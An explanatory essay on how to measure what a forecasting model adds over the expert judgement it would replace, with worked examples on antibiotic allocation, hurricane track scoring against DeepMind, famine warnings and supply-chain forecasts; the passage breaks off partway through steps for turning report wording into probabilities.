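# Measuring what a forecasting model adds over the expert judgement it would replace

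## What a forecasting model replaces, and why the record is often missing

A forecasting model is a procedure, now usually a computer program, that uses data about the past to predict what will happen, such as how much rain will fall next week or how many patients a hospital will admit. Organisations adopt these models hoping to make better decisions. But somebody was nearly always making those decisions before the model, with their own expectations about the future. The model's value depends on how good those expectations were, and often nobody recorded them.

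Suppose a district health officer receives 600 courses of an antibiotic every quarter and divides them among three clinics. This quarter she sends 300 to the clinic in town, 200 to the one in the valley and 100 to the one at the border. She bases the split on conversations with a nurse or two, her memory of what last year's rains did, and a feeling that the town will be busy. She writes none of this down, so the files contain only a delivery note listing the three quantities.

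Her forecast is how many patients she expects to need the drug at each clinic, and her decision is what she loads on the truck. These can differ. She may have expected 150 patients at the border but sent 100 courses because the road was bad or because unused stock spoils there. An implied forecast is the expectation that would make the shipment sensible, and working it out from the delivery note requires assumptions about such costs and constraints.

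Current practice is the way the district makes its forecasts and decisions now, and would go on making them if it did not adopt a model. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the model, which here means the outcome under current practice. It does not mean a world without forecasts, since the truck would have left in any case. Added value is then a subtraction:

> added value = average loss under current practice − average loss with the model, on the same cases

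Loss is whatever the organisation wants to reduce. For the health officer, it might be the number of patients who go without the drug. Suppose that 240 patients need it in town, 210 in the valley and 150 at the border. Her shipment leaves 10 patients short in the valley and 50 at the border, a total of 60, or 20 per clinic. A model that divided the same 600 courses into 250, 200 and 150 would have left only the valley short, by 10 patients, or 3.3 per clinic. The model's added value for that quarter is the difference, 16.7 patients per clinic.

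The officer and the model must be compared on the same cases. If the officer's record came from the rainy season and the model's from the dry one, the subtraction would mix differences between the seasons with differences between the forecasters. Using the same cases also simplifies the calculation. The valley clinic gets 200 courses either way, so its ten unserved patients cancel out, and all the added value comes from the places where the two shipments differ. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of cancellation to narrow the range of possible answers when some outcomes are unknown.

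### Three comparisons that people confuse

People who say a model "works" may have any of three comparisons in mind, and a good result in one does not imply a good result in the others.

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Model against a simple rule | Has the model found anything in the data that a forecast without expertise would miss? |
| Model alone against expert alone | Should the model take over the forecast? |
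| Expert with the model against expert without it | Should the expert have the model to hand? |

A simple rule is a way of forecasting that needs no expertise, such as "the same as last quarter". Testing a model against one is easy because an analyst can compute the rule's forecast for any past period without consulting anyone. But the result doesn't show how the model compares with the health officer unless she follows that rule.

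Comparing the model alone with the expert alone takes more work because it requires a record of the expert's forecasts. In medicine the models are often clinical prediction rules, short formulas that estimate a patient's chance of having a disease. According to *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, some researchers want developers to make this comparison while they are still deriving or validating the rule, because a rule that adds nothing to clinical judgement does not justify a study of its impact. Of the 56 studies of cancer models in the review *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making*, 40 compared the model with clinicians, 15 with established clinical tools, and one with both. A comparison with an established tool shows what the model adds to current practice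 only where doctors follow the tool.

When the stakes are high, a person usually makes the final decision, so the comparison that matters is between the expert with the model and the expert without it. Its result can differ from that of comparing the model with the expert, because experts may ignore a good model or follow a bad one. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) made both comparisons in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges decide whether to release an arrested person on a signature or require cash bail. A formula based mostly on criminal history scores the risk that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and recommends either signature release or cash bail. The researchers randomised, case by case, whether the judge saw the recommendation.

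In interim data, judges who had not seen the formula's recommendation decided differently from it in 30% of 943 cases, compared with about 25% of 948 cases for judges who had seen it. The formula therefore changed some decisions, but it did not make them more accurate. Judges were wrong about who would miss court or offend just as often with it as without it. The formula alone would have done worse than the judges, mainly because it would have required cash bail from more people who would neither have missed court nor offended. The trial had no arm in which the formula decided alone, so the researchers had to calculate bounds for this comparison from the cases they had.

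The wider evidence on experts assisted by AI is more favourable to the AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. For 171 of the results, the experimenters had also tested the AI alone, and there people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The same team's 2024 review, mostly of older kinds of AI, had found much the same pattern. These are averages over very different tasks, including creative ones, and cannot be used to predict the result in a particular forecasting office. They do show that a manager can truthfully report that a model has improved the experts' work even when the model alone would have done better.

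### Clinical versus statistical prediction

Psychologists have been comparing the formula alone with the expert alone for almost a century. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces the practice to a 1928 study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. The sociologist Burgess counted how many of 21 factors were favourable or unfavourable for each man. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this tally at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizable share of cases undecided. In 1943 Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that used two variables, a test score and the high school record. The counsellors had both, plus questionnaires and an interview with each student. They did as well as the equation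 for women and worse for men. Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about 20 such studies, and in all but one the formula did at least as well as the clinicians. Meehl scored that one for the clinicians, but its test statistics were inflated and it should have counted as a tie. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis of 136 studies, found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. By Grove and Meehl's count, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were roughly a tie and 8 favoured the clinician.

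These studies concern health and human behaviour. Grove and his co-authors left out studies in which the two methods judged different people, and comparisons in which clinicians could skip hard cases but the formula could not. In most of the remaining studies, the clinician had all the formula's information and more, so any unfairness favoured the clinician, which makes the result hard to attribute to an unfair comparison. But the studies measure accuracy and don't show whether decisions would have been better. They also cover only judgements that could be scored as a hit rate or a correlation, which excludes guesses like the health officer's.

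The lopsided score does not hold in every area of medicine. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) found 46 comparisons between prediction rules and doctors' judgement. In 36 of them, both missed a similar share of diagnoses. In two, the rule missed fewer but called more healthy people ill, and whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful one considers each kind of mistake.

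### Scoring a forecast

When forecasts are probabilities, the usual measure of error is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

> Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose now that the health officer oversees ten clinics and has to give the probability that each will run out of the antibiotic. Four run out. The simple rule gives every clinic the long-run frequency, which is also 40%.

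| Forecaster | Forecasts and outcomes | Brier score | Skill over the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 40% for all ten clinics; four ran out | 0.24 | 0% |
| Officer | 90% for five clinics, of which four ran out; 10% for the other five, of which none did | 0.09 | 62.5% |
| Model | 60% for five clinics, of which three ran out; 20% for the other five, of which one did | 0.20 | 17% |

Skill is the percentage by which a forecast's error is smaller than that of a stated baseline. The model's error is 0.20 and the baseline's is 0.24, so its skill is 1 − 0.20/0.24, or 17%. Measured against the officer, the same model has a skill of minus 122%, so a skill figure is meaningless without its baseline.

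The example also separates two qualities that a single score combines. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The model and the simple rule are both perfectly calibrated. For the model, three of the five clinics at 60% ran out, and one of the five at 20%. The officer is slightly off, because four of her five clinics at 90% ran out and none of those at 10% did. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate the cases where the event happens from those where it does not. The simple rule has none, because it treats every clinic alike, and the model has only a little. The officer's discrimination far outweighs her small errors in calibration, because every clinic that ran out was among the five she put at 90%.

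*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) splits the Brier score into the variance of the outcomes, minus a discrimination term, plus a calibration error. The variance depends only on how often the event happens, so it is the same for everyone who forecasts the same cases. The officer's score is 0.24 − 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.09, and the model's is 0.24 − 0.04 + 0 = 0.20. Mandel and Barnes applied the formula to 1,514 forecasts from a strategic intelligence unit and got 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074. That is 69% lower than the score of a forecaster who knows only how often events of this kind happen.

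The Brier score can serve as the loss in the formula for added value, and often it has to, because nobody has measured anything closer to the decision. But it is only a proxy, so it can improve without any benefit to patients. For example, more accurate probabilities for a clinic with six months of stock lower the score but don't affect any patient's care.

### Why nobody writes the guess down

Computing the officer's 0.09 requires her ten probabilities, which rarely exist in real offices. This is partly because people habitually settle forecasts on the telephone or in a meeting, and have no further use for the number once the truck has left.

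Companies often record the guess only as part of another document. Goodwin, Hoover and colleagues (2023), in *Business forecasting methods*, surveyed 370 managers and interviewed 20 forecasters and consultants, who told them that companies often confuse forecasts with targets, budgets and plans. Some interviewees described staff who raised demand forecasts to please their seniors, and others described sales units that kept forecasts low to earn credit for beating them. A figure labelled "forecast" in a company's files may therefore not be what anyone there expected to happen.

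Revisions also go unrecorded. Goodwin and colleagues heard that forecasters often changed a program's settings, or the stretch of history it used, until it produced the number they wanted. Anyone who later opened the file would take that number for the output of a statistical method. Only half of the firms kept a database of past sales, so the others had no record of outcomes either. Barely half checked whether their adjustments improved the forecast. Such a check can be useful. A forecaster at an American maker of medical equipment found that upward adjustments, two thirds of the total, generally increased the errors, while downward ones tended to reduce them.

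Vague forecasts are also hard to score. An analyst who writes that a coup "could" happen cannot be wrong. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* raises the worry that constant warnings against overconfidence push analysts, who have to answer for their mistakes, to express more uncertainty than their knowledge warrants. *Verbal probabilities* notes that many organisations also regard words as the more honest way to express a vague belief, because a number would suggest a precision they do not have. Mandel and Barnes set aside about 16% of the forecasts they collected as too imprecise, because these had no number, only words like "could" or "might". Of the forecasts with numbers, about a fifth described the event too loosely for anyone to say for certain whether it had happened.

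Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, report that most intelligence organisations do not track the accuracy of their forecasts, and so do not know how accurate they are or which way their analysts' errors tend to run. Mandel and Barnes attribute this to the scarcity of numeric probabilities, the lack of routine follow-up on outcomes, a late start by behavioural scientists in offering guidance, and some nervousness about what tracking would reveal. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, report open resistance from many in the American intelligence community, who preferred to judge an analysis by critical review.

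A missing record gives a developer no grounds for assuming that an expert's guesses were bad or that the expert must be easy to beat. In the unit that Mandel and Barnes studied, 94% of the forecasts fell on the right side of 50%, and the analysts' most common fault was underconfidence. That unit may well be better than most, though, because it already writes down numbers and lets researchers score them.

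### Specifying current practice

Before anyone can measure current practice, they have to say what it is. This is difficult because, as Guerdan and colleagues remark, the existing policy is generally under-specified and depends on factors that are not in the data. For the health officer, a useful description might run as follows.

| What to establish | In the invented district |
|---|---|
| Who makes the guess | The health officer, or her deputy when she is on leave |
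| When it becomes final | Two days before the truck leaves |
| What information is to hand | Past delivery notes and calls with nurses; stock counts from the town clinic only |
| What tools help | A spreadsheet that starts from last quarter's quantities |
| Who can overrule it | The regional pharmacist, who changes the shipment about once a year |

Every line affects the comparison. A model tested with stock counts from the week after the truck leaves has an advantage it will never have in service. If the pharmacist changes shipments, current practice is the officer and the pharmacist together, and scoring the officer's first draft would measure an allocation that no clinic received. The line about tools may show that current practice is already close to a simple rule. *Decision-Aware Learning for Optimizing Health Supply Chains* (Chung, Rostami and colleagues, 2022) reports that the government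 of Sierra Leone was allocating medicines with an Excel tool that worked mainly from a three-month average of demand.

The *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would make a description of this kind compulsory for large companies that automate decisions about matters such as credit, housing or health care. They would have to describe "the baseline process being enhanced or replaced", along with its known harms and failures. This would require them to examine the old process, though not to measure its accuracy. LegiScan shows no progress on the bill since 25 June 2025, when it was introduced and referred to a Senate committee.

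If the description of what the model replaces is wrong, a model that makes forecasts worse can seem to improve them. In the example with ten clinics, where lower scores are better, the model scored 0.20. It seems to improve on the simple rule, which scored 0.24, by 0.04, but it is worse than the officer, who scored 0.09, by 0.11. A developer who reports only the comparison with the rule is being accurate, but a district that buys the model on that basis to replace the officer will get worse forecasts.

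A comparison can also understate what the model adds. Suppose this officer is the best in the country, and most of her colleagues would score 0.23 at the same clinics. A ministry that tested the model only against her would reject it, even though it would have helped most of her colleagues. Studies with volunteer experts have the same problem when the volunteers are better, or less hurried, than the people who do the job. The cancer studies used 12 clinicians per model on average, but the number ranged from 1 to 109, and one clinician's performance is weak evidence of how clinicians perform in general.

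Written procedures mislead in a similar way. The ministry's manual may tell officers to collect stock counts from every clinic and to allow for outbreaks, and someone who did all of that might score 0.15. The model would do 0.05 worse than that person, but it does 0.03 better than officers who get a count from one clinic and have an afternoon to fill the truck. Those officers will keep dividing the antibiotics if the ministry rejects the model.

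## Comparing a model with forecasts that experts put on file

Some organisations do keep their experts' forecasts, each with a date on it. Weather services have the best archives, and famine warning systems and many manufacturers have usable ones. With an archive, a developer can compare a model with the experts without asking anyone to guess again. The two sets of forecasts rarely match as they stand, though, and matching them takes four steps:

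1. Align the place, the period and the target, so that both forecasts answer the same question.
2. Keep only the cases that both sides forecast.
3. Check what each side could have known when it forecast. The date after which no information may reach either of them is the information cut-off.
4. Score both against the same record of what happened.

### How the National Hurricane Center scores its forecasters

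The US government's National Hurricane Center, which forecasts tropical storms in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific, follows these steps every year and publishes the results. Every six hours during a storm, its forecasters issue an official forecast of the position of the storm's centre and the strength of its winds at eight times from 12 to 120 hours ahead. After the season, the Center compares these forecasts with the "best track", a reconstruction of each storm's path and strength. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for the 2025 season.

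Hurricane forecasts are easy to align because the forecasters and the models all give a position for the same storm at the same hour. The error is the distance between that position and the best track. A forecast counts only if the storm was a tropical cyclone both at the start of the forecast and at the hour being forecast. If a storm dies on the third day, its five-day forecast is not scored, so the scores do not measure whether the forecasters or the models were better at predicting that it would die.

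The second step can change the result a good deal. Google DeepMind's weather model was not available for the first two Atlantic storms of 2025, so the Center left those storms out when it compared the model with its forecasters. Over all 148 cases of the season, the official forecast for 48 hours ahead was off by 53.4 nautical miles on average. Over the 135 cases in the matched sample, the official forecast was off by 49.2 and DeepMind's by 41.4. Comparing the official error for the full season with DeepMind's error for the matched sample would give the model a lead of 12 nautical miles, but its lead on the same cases was 7.8.

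The third step is mostly about timing. A forecast cycle that starts at noon, Universal Time, ends when the Center publishes its forecast at 15:00. The main American weather model, the GFS, starts from the same noon conditions but finishes at about 16:00. The Center calls it a "late" model because forecasters cannot use it in time, and calls models that arrive in time "early". To get an early version of the GFS, the Center takes the 06:00 run and shifts it so that its noon position for the storm matches the storm's actual position at noon. Only early versions enter the comparison, because nobody could have published a late model's forecast at 15:00.

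The Center's simple rule for storm tracks is CLIPER5, a formula that combines the storm's current motion with the behaviour of past storms and uses no information about the present state of the atmosphere. The Center treats CLIPER5's error as the "no-skill" level and measures the skill of every other forecast against it. CLIPER5 can start from the position and motion that forecasters estimated at the time, or from the best track, which did not exist until later. The best-track version has much smaller errors, so using it to judge live forecasts would make the forecasters look less skilful than they were. The Center therefore uses the version with live inputs.

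### DeepMind against the official forecast

DeepMind's model produces several alternative forecasts for the same storm, called an ensemble, and the Center scored their average. These are some of the Atlantic results for 2025, with average errors in nautical miles.

| Hours ahead | Cases | CLIPER5 | Official forecast | DeepMind | DeepMind's error compared with the official one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
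| 12 | 193 | 41.0 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 4% smaller |
| 24 | 170 | 88.8 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 15% smaller |
| 48 | 135 | 191.0 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 16% smaller |
| 72 | 103 | 293.5 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 18% smaller |
| 96 | 78 | 377.2 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 2% smaller |
| 120 | 59 | 428.8 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 3% larger |

Cangialosi and colleagues write that DeepMind "slightly" outperformed the official forecast from 12 to 72 hours, although its error was 15 to 18% smaller at one to three days. The choice of baseline may explain the modest wording. Measured against CLIPER5, the official forecast has a skill of 72% at 72 hours and DeepMind 77%, which looks like a small difference on a chart. CLIPER5's error is more than three times the forecasters', and good forecasts all get similar skill scores against such a weak baseline. The last column is better for deciding whether to rely on the model instead of the forecasters.

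Claims about lead time also depend on the baseline. eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that a DeepMind paper in *Nature* found the model's three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, a gain of one day. The gain over the Center's forecasters in the Atlantic in 2025 was smaller, roughly half a day. DeepMind's error at 48 hours was about the same as the official error at 36, and its error at 72 hours was a little larger than the official error at 60.

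The official forecast and DeepMind's model were almost level on wind strength in the Atlantic. The official forecast had the smaller error at 12, 24, 96 and 120 hours, DeepMind's had the smaller error at 36, 48 and 60, and they tied at 72. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), an article by the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry for a Florida television station, reports that DeepMind beat the official intensity forecast across most periods. These averages don't support that claim. The forecasters also did better than the models on rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day. Among storms from 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts caught more of these episodes than the guidance available to forecasters did. The episodes are a small share of all forecasts, so a season's average is a poor measure of how well they were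 predicted.

In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's track forecasts beat the official ones from 36 hours onwards, and by 27% at four days. The official forecasts of wind strength were better than DeepMind's at every lead time. In the Atlantic, DeepMind's track forecasts were barely better than the official ones at four days, the lead time at which their advantage was largest in the Pacific. It would be rash to look for a meteorological reason for this difference, because there were only 78 cases at four days in one ocean and 66 in the other. Forecasts come every six hours, so many of those cases belong to the same few storms, and a significance test has to allow for that.

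The 2026 results so far favour the model more strongly. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives figures that James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, compiled up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific together. DeepMind's track errors at five days were as much as 30% smaller than those of the official forecasts. DeepMind and the forecasters predicted wind strength about equally well, and HCCA, a blend of several models that corrects for their recent biases, did best. Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) reports that DeepMind was still ahead on track accuracy in both oceans by mid-October.

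Most of that evidence comes from the Pacific. The Atlantic had only ten named storms in 2026, of which one, Isaias, became a hurricane, according to *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) by NOAA, the agency that runs the Center. Michael Brennan, the Center's director, says in Meszaros (2026), *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, that DeepMind predicted Isaias's path better than the other models, but that the official forecast was better on its strength.

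The model also changed between the two seasons. In September 2025, in the middle of the season, Google updated the part that tracks hurricanes, and in 2026 it raised the maximum size of the ensemble from 50 forecasts to 1,000. Both seasons' results are labelled DeepMind even though they come from different versions. An archive needs to record the model's version number with each forecast so that readers can tell which version produced a score.

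Track error also doesn't measure stability, which users of hurricane forecasts want. A county deciding whether to evacuate needs a forecast that does not swing back and forth every six hours. The Center's forecasters therefore move their track gradually when the models jump, and accept some loss of accuracy. For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed the western Hawaiian islands in September 2026, DeepMind's model had a much smaller average error, but its forecasts jumped around before settling on a shift to the east. Franklin thought the official forecast had homed in on the track sooner, and with steadier timing. If stability matters to the decision, the loss function should include it, because a comparison on distance alone penalizes the forecasters for keeping their track stable.

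### When the experts have already seen the model

The Center's forecasters have used computer guidance in official forecasts for decades, working from physics-based models and blends of them. According to an AFP report carried by eNCA, Dan Brown, the Center's operations chief, said the Center began using AI models in operations in late June 2025 and added DeepMind to some of its blends in 2026. The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* confirms that forecasters began using AI systems as guidance for official forecasts during the 2025 season, as they gained experience with them.

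The table above therefore compares DeepMind alone with forecasters who had some access to DeepMind. The archive does not contain the forecasts they would have issued if the model had not existed.

The effect on the comparison can go either way. Suppose that forecasters working without the model would put a storm 100 miles east of where it ends up, and the model puts it 60 miles east. If the forecasters see the model and give it a quarter of the weight, they will be 90 miles out. The archive then shows the model ahead by 30 miles, although it is 40 miles better than what the forecasters would have done without it. When both err on the same side, the rule is:

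> measured lead = (1 − weight given to the model) × true lead

As the forecasters come to trust the model, its measured lead over them shrinks, and if they copy its forecasts the lead is zero. A manager who reads only the scores could then cancel the model because it appears to add nothing.

Using the model's forecast can reverse the ranking when the forecasters' own error and the model's are on opposite sides. Suppose the forecasters would be 60 miles too far east on their own and the model is 40 miles too far west. The forecasters would then do worse than the model by 20 miles, but if they average the two forecasts, they end up 10 miles too far east and beat the model by 30 miles.

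Nobody knows how much weight the forecasters gave DeepMind in 2025. It probably varied, because they were still learning how far to trust the AI systems, and Cangialosi and colleagues note that forecasts from some of these systems did not always arrive in time for routine use. Hogsett, who was then the Center's science officer, says in the Q&A that the official forecast surpasses any individual model. That is true in the Center's three-year comparison for Atlantic tracks, which does not include DeepMind, but not for Atlantic tracks in 2025, even though the forecasters could look at DeepMind's forecast.

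Official forecasts from the seasons before the AI models arrived can provide a cleaner baseline. Some years have storms that are harder to forecast, so raw errors are not comparable between seasons, but measuring skill relative to CLIPER5 roughly corrects for this. At 72 hours, the official Atlantic forecasts had a skill of 70% in 2020–2024 and 71% in 2025. In the eastern Pacific, skill rose from 69% to 76% between the same periods. AI may have contributed to the rise, but official forecasts had been improving for decades without it. The correction is also weak at long range. In an unpublished study of 1990 to 2009, the Center found that CLIPER5's errors explained 67% of the year-to-year variance in official Atlantic and Pacific track errors at 24 hours, but only 23% at 120 hours.

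The other way is to run the model on storms from those earlier seasons and compare its forecasts with the official ones on file. The developer must know what the training data include. DeepMind's model was trained on weather records going back to 1940 and a worldwide archive of hurricane tracks, so the current version's training data may well include the storms of 2022. A fair test needs a version whose training data stop before the first test season.

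### Famine warnings

In famine warning, the most important archive of expert forecasts belongs to the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US Agency for International Development set up in 1985. Its analysts combine data on rain, prices, harvests and conflict with their own judgement to place each area in one of five phases, from 1 (minimal food insecurity) to 5 (famine), for the present and the months ahead. Governments and aid agencies use the projections to decide where to send food.

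*An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network food security* (2024) scores these projections for 24 African countries and Yemen from 2016 on. It compares the near-term projection in each report with the assessment of current conditions in the next. The projections gave the right phase 78% of the time, and nearly all the misses were by a single phase. Three simple rules were also scored. Assuming no change since the last report was right 76% of the time, using the worse of the last two phases was right 74% of the time, and repeating the phase from the same season a year earlier was right 67% of the time.

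The analysts were wrong in 22% of cases and the "no change" rule in 24%, a skill of about 8% over the rule. The analysts' 78% accuracy sounds much better than that because food security in most places stays the same from one report to the next. Accuracy was about 92% in Uganda, where most areas are in Phase 1 most of the time and a projection of Phase 1 is usually right. It was 57% in Somalia and 60% in South Sudan. In the second half of 2019, rain forecasts for Somalia were badly wrong, and flash floods followed a long drought. In South Sudan the usual cause of error was fighting, which can break out without warning.

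Overall accuracy also doesn't show whether a forecaster sees changes coming. Suppose that 76 of 100 areas stay in the same phase and 24 move. A forecast of "no change" everywhere is right about the 76 and misses every move. An analyst who gets 76 stable areas and two moves right scores 78, and so does an analyst who gets 70 stable areas and eight moves right. An aid agency would much prefer the second analyst, provided the extra false alarms are not too expensive. Telling the two apart requires a separate score for the areas that changed, or a report of the share of real crises each forecaster caught.

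Measured accuracy also depends on the unit of area. Backer and Billing (2021), whose study the evaluation summarises, put FEWS NET's accuracy at 84% over an earlier period. They divided the map into equal squares, so one large farming zone counted many times, whereas the evaluation counts each combination of district and livelihood zone once. The two studies also cover different countries, years and forecast horizons, so the gap between 84% and the evaluation's 78% is not evidence that the analysts got worse.

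Famine archives are weakest at the fourth step, scoring against the same outcome, because these studies treat FEWS NET's own next assessment as the truth. If the analysts have the wrong picture of a district that nobody can visit, they may project Phase 2 and assess it as Phase 2 four months later. The projection would then count as correct even though people were going hungry. Analysts may also be slow to change a phase they have already published, which would make both their projections and the "no change" rule look more accurate than they are. The Hurricane Center also reconstructs its own best tracks, which it calls subjectively smoothed, but satellites and aircraft have usually seen where the storm was, whereas hunger is harder to observe. Surveys of malnutrition or deaths by another organisation would be a better check where they exist, though even these cannot show what would have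 happened without the aid that a warning brought in.

A model trained on the same assessments has the same problem. It learns to predict what FEWS NET's analysts will conclude, and its score drops when it is right about hunger and they are wrong.

Busker, van den Hurk and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Food-Security Crises in the Horn of Africa Using Machine Learning*, made one of the few direct comparisons between a model and FEWS NET's analysts. Their model combines many decision trees and draws on more than 20 datasets covering weather, prices, conflict and past food security in Kenya, Somalia and Ethiopia. They trained it on data from 2009 to 2019, tested it on data from 2019 to 2022, and compared its predictions for eight months ahead with FEWS NET's outlooks for the same horizon. The model did about as well as the analysts in pastoral areas, where people live from herds, and in areas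 that mix herding with crops, but it did clearly worse in crop-farming areas.

The test period was short, and much of it fell within a single drought from 2020 to 2023. The model was also poor at predicting the start of crises. Even three months ahead, it predicted only 20% of the 96 crisis onsets in pastoral areas and between 20% and 50% of the 22 in mixed areas. It also could not simply replace the analysts where its forecasts matched theirs, because it is trained to predict their assessments of the current situation and uses those assessments as an input. If FEWS NET stopped making them, the model would have nothing to update from.

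A much larger study, *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning* (Machefer, Ronco and colleagues, November 2026), used data from 80 countries to forecast whether an area would be in Phase 3 or worse three, six and nine months later. It compared its models with a naive forecast that the status will persist, which leaves open whether they would beat FEWS NET's analysts. On FEWS NET's data, one of the two main models was significantly better than the naive forecast overall. The other was significantly better only in areas whose status changed at some point. In areas where the status never changes, the naive forecast is always right and a model can at best equal it, so including those areas dilutes any advantage. However, forecasters can't know which areas belong in the restricted test until afterwards.

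Their results for Afghanistan show how far a score can depend on the target. They used a measure whose no-skill value equals the share of cases that are crises. The model scored 0.963 on the classifications of the IPC, a separate system that reaches its phases by consensus, and 0.404 on FEWS NET's. But the IPC data start later, in a period of frequent crises, and 91% of their cases are crises, against 29% of FEWS NET's. The model's gain over the no-skill value was therefore larger on FEWS NET's data (about 0.11) than on the IPC's (about 0.06), despite the lower score.

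*AI can boost, not replace, early warning systems that predict hunger crises* (Button, 2026) presents FEWS NET's own case for keeping analysts. Button is the network's communications lead and quotes several of its staff. They argue that a model trained in the Horn of Africa would misread Central American coffee districts, and that no model has data on a shock like the war in Ukraine before it happens. They also recall an attempt to count cattle from satellite images, which failed because the satellite passed at noon, when the cattle were standing under trees. A model that relies on a government's price data breaks when the government stops publishing them.

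These are good reasons to expect models to fail in certain places, but Button gives no figures on whether analysts do better there. The independent evaluation found that analysts were least accurate in the countries with sudden floods and fighting. A model might have done even worse in Somalia in 2019, so this finding doesn't refute Button's argument. Scoring both on the districts where something unprecedented happened would test it. Button also argues that governments share information with people they have come to trust. Accuracy scores don't measure this, but it affects whether there would be data to forecast from.

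### Forecast value added in supply chains

Companies usually forecast demand in steps. A program produces a statistical forecast, a planner adjusts it, and it often changes again in a meeting with the sales staff. If the company saves the forecast from each step, it can score each one against actual sales. A step's forecast value added is its improvement over the step before. Here are the figures for an invented wholesaler with 100 medical products.

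| Step | Average error, boxes per product | Value added by the step |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule: same as last month | 50.0 | |
| Statistical forecast | 40.0 | +10.0 |
| After the planner's adjustments | 38.8 | +1.2 |
| After the sales meeting | 42.0 | −3.2 |

Suppose a supplier offers a new model with an average error of 39 boxes. The wholesaler currently uses the final figure, which has an average error of 42, so the model would reduce the error by 3 boxes. Ignoring the sales meeting would reduce it by 3.2 boxes, without the wholesaler having to buy anything. Scoring only the forecasts at the start and end of the process would not have shown this.

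An average can also hide good and bad changes within one step. Suppose the planner in the example leaves 40 products alone and changes the forecasts for the other 60. Thirty large changes each cut the error by 8 boxes, and thirty small ones each raise it by 4. The average error over all 100 products falls by 1.2 boxes. If the planner had made only the large changes, it would have fallen by 2.4 boxes.

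Real planners show a similar pattern. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies. In three of the four, the planners' adjustments made the forecasts more accurate on average. Larger adjustments tended to help more, and small ones often made the forecasts worse, plausibly because a planner who makes a big change usually has information the program lacks, such as a coming promotion, while many small changes are tinkering. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners were optimistic about sales. The American maker of medical equipment in Goodwin and colleagues' survey had found the same difference between upward and downward changes.

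For a developer, the right comparison is therefore with the planners' adjusted forecast. In three of these four companies, a new model that only just beat the program's statistical forecast could still be worse than what the planners sent to the warehouse. Splitting the comparison by the size and direction of the adjustment is also useful, because a company might use the model for most products and leave promotions to the planners.

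The files need checking first, because a "statistical forecast" on record may come from a program whose settings someone adjusted to get that forecast. Planners also see the program's number before they change it, so their value added is what they contribute on top of that particular program, and it can change when the program does. If a new model already allows for promotions and the planners keep adding them by hand, the company will count each promotion twice, and adjustments that improved the old forecast will make the new one worse.

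## Turning the wording of old reports into probabilities

Forecasters record their predictions of hurricane positions, famine phases and sales as numbers or fixed categories. In many other offices, the only record of what an expert expected is a sentence in a report, but calculating a Brier score requires a probability. Researchers therefore ask later readers what probability the wording conveys. The number a reader assigns is an imputed probability.

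Readers can badly misjudge the probability a writer had in mind. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed among themselves that the plan had about a 30% chance of success. In their written advice to President Kennedy, they said only that it had "a fair chance", as Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) recount in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. The general who wrote this meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable. A researcher with only the written advice would also have to guess what probability it meant.

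### From a sentence to a Brier score

Suppose the district health officer's report for the first quarter contains this sentence: "The border clinic will likely run short of antibiotics once the rains begin." Scoring it takes six steps.

1. Extract every statement about the future, including the dull ones, because a coder who picks the memorable forecasts will get a biased sample. Explanations of past events and conditional forecasts ("if the road floods, ...") go on separate lists.
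2. Decide whether anyone could establish what happened. Here they could, if the clinic kept stock records.
3. Fix the event and the deadline before looking up the outcome. "Run short" might become "have no stock for three days in a row between 1 April and 30 June".
4. Turn the wording into a number. Several readers who do not know the outcome read the whole report and write down the probability they think it conveys, whatever their own opinion.
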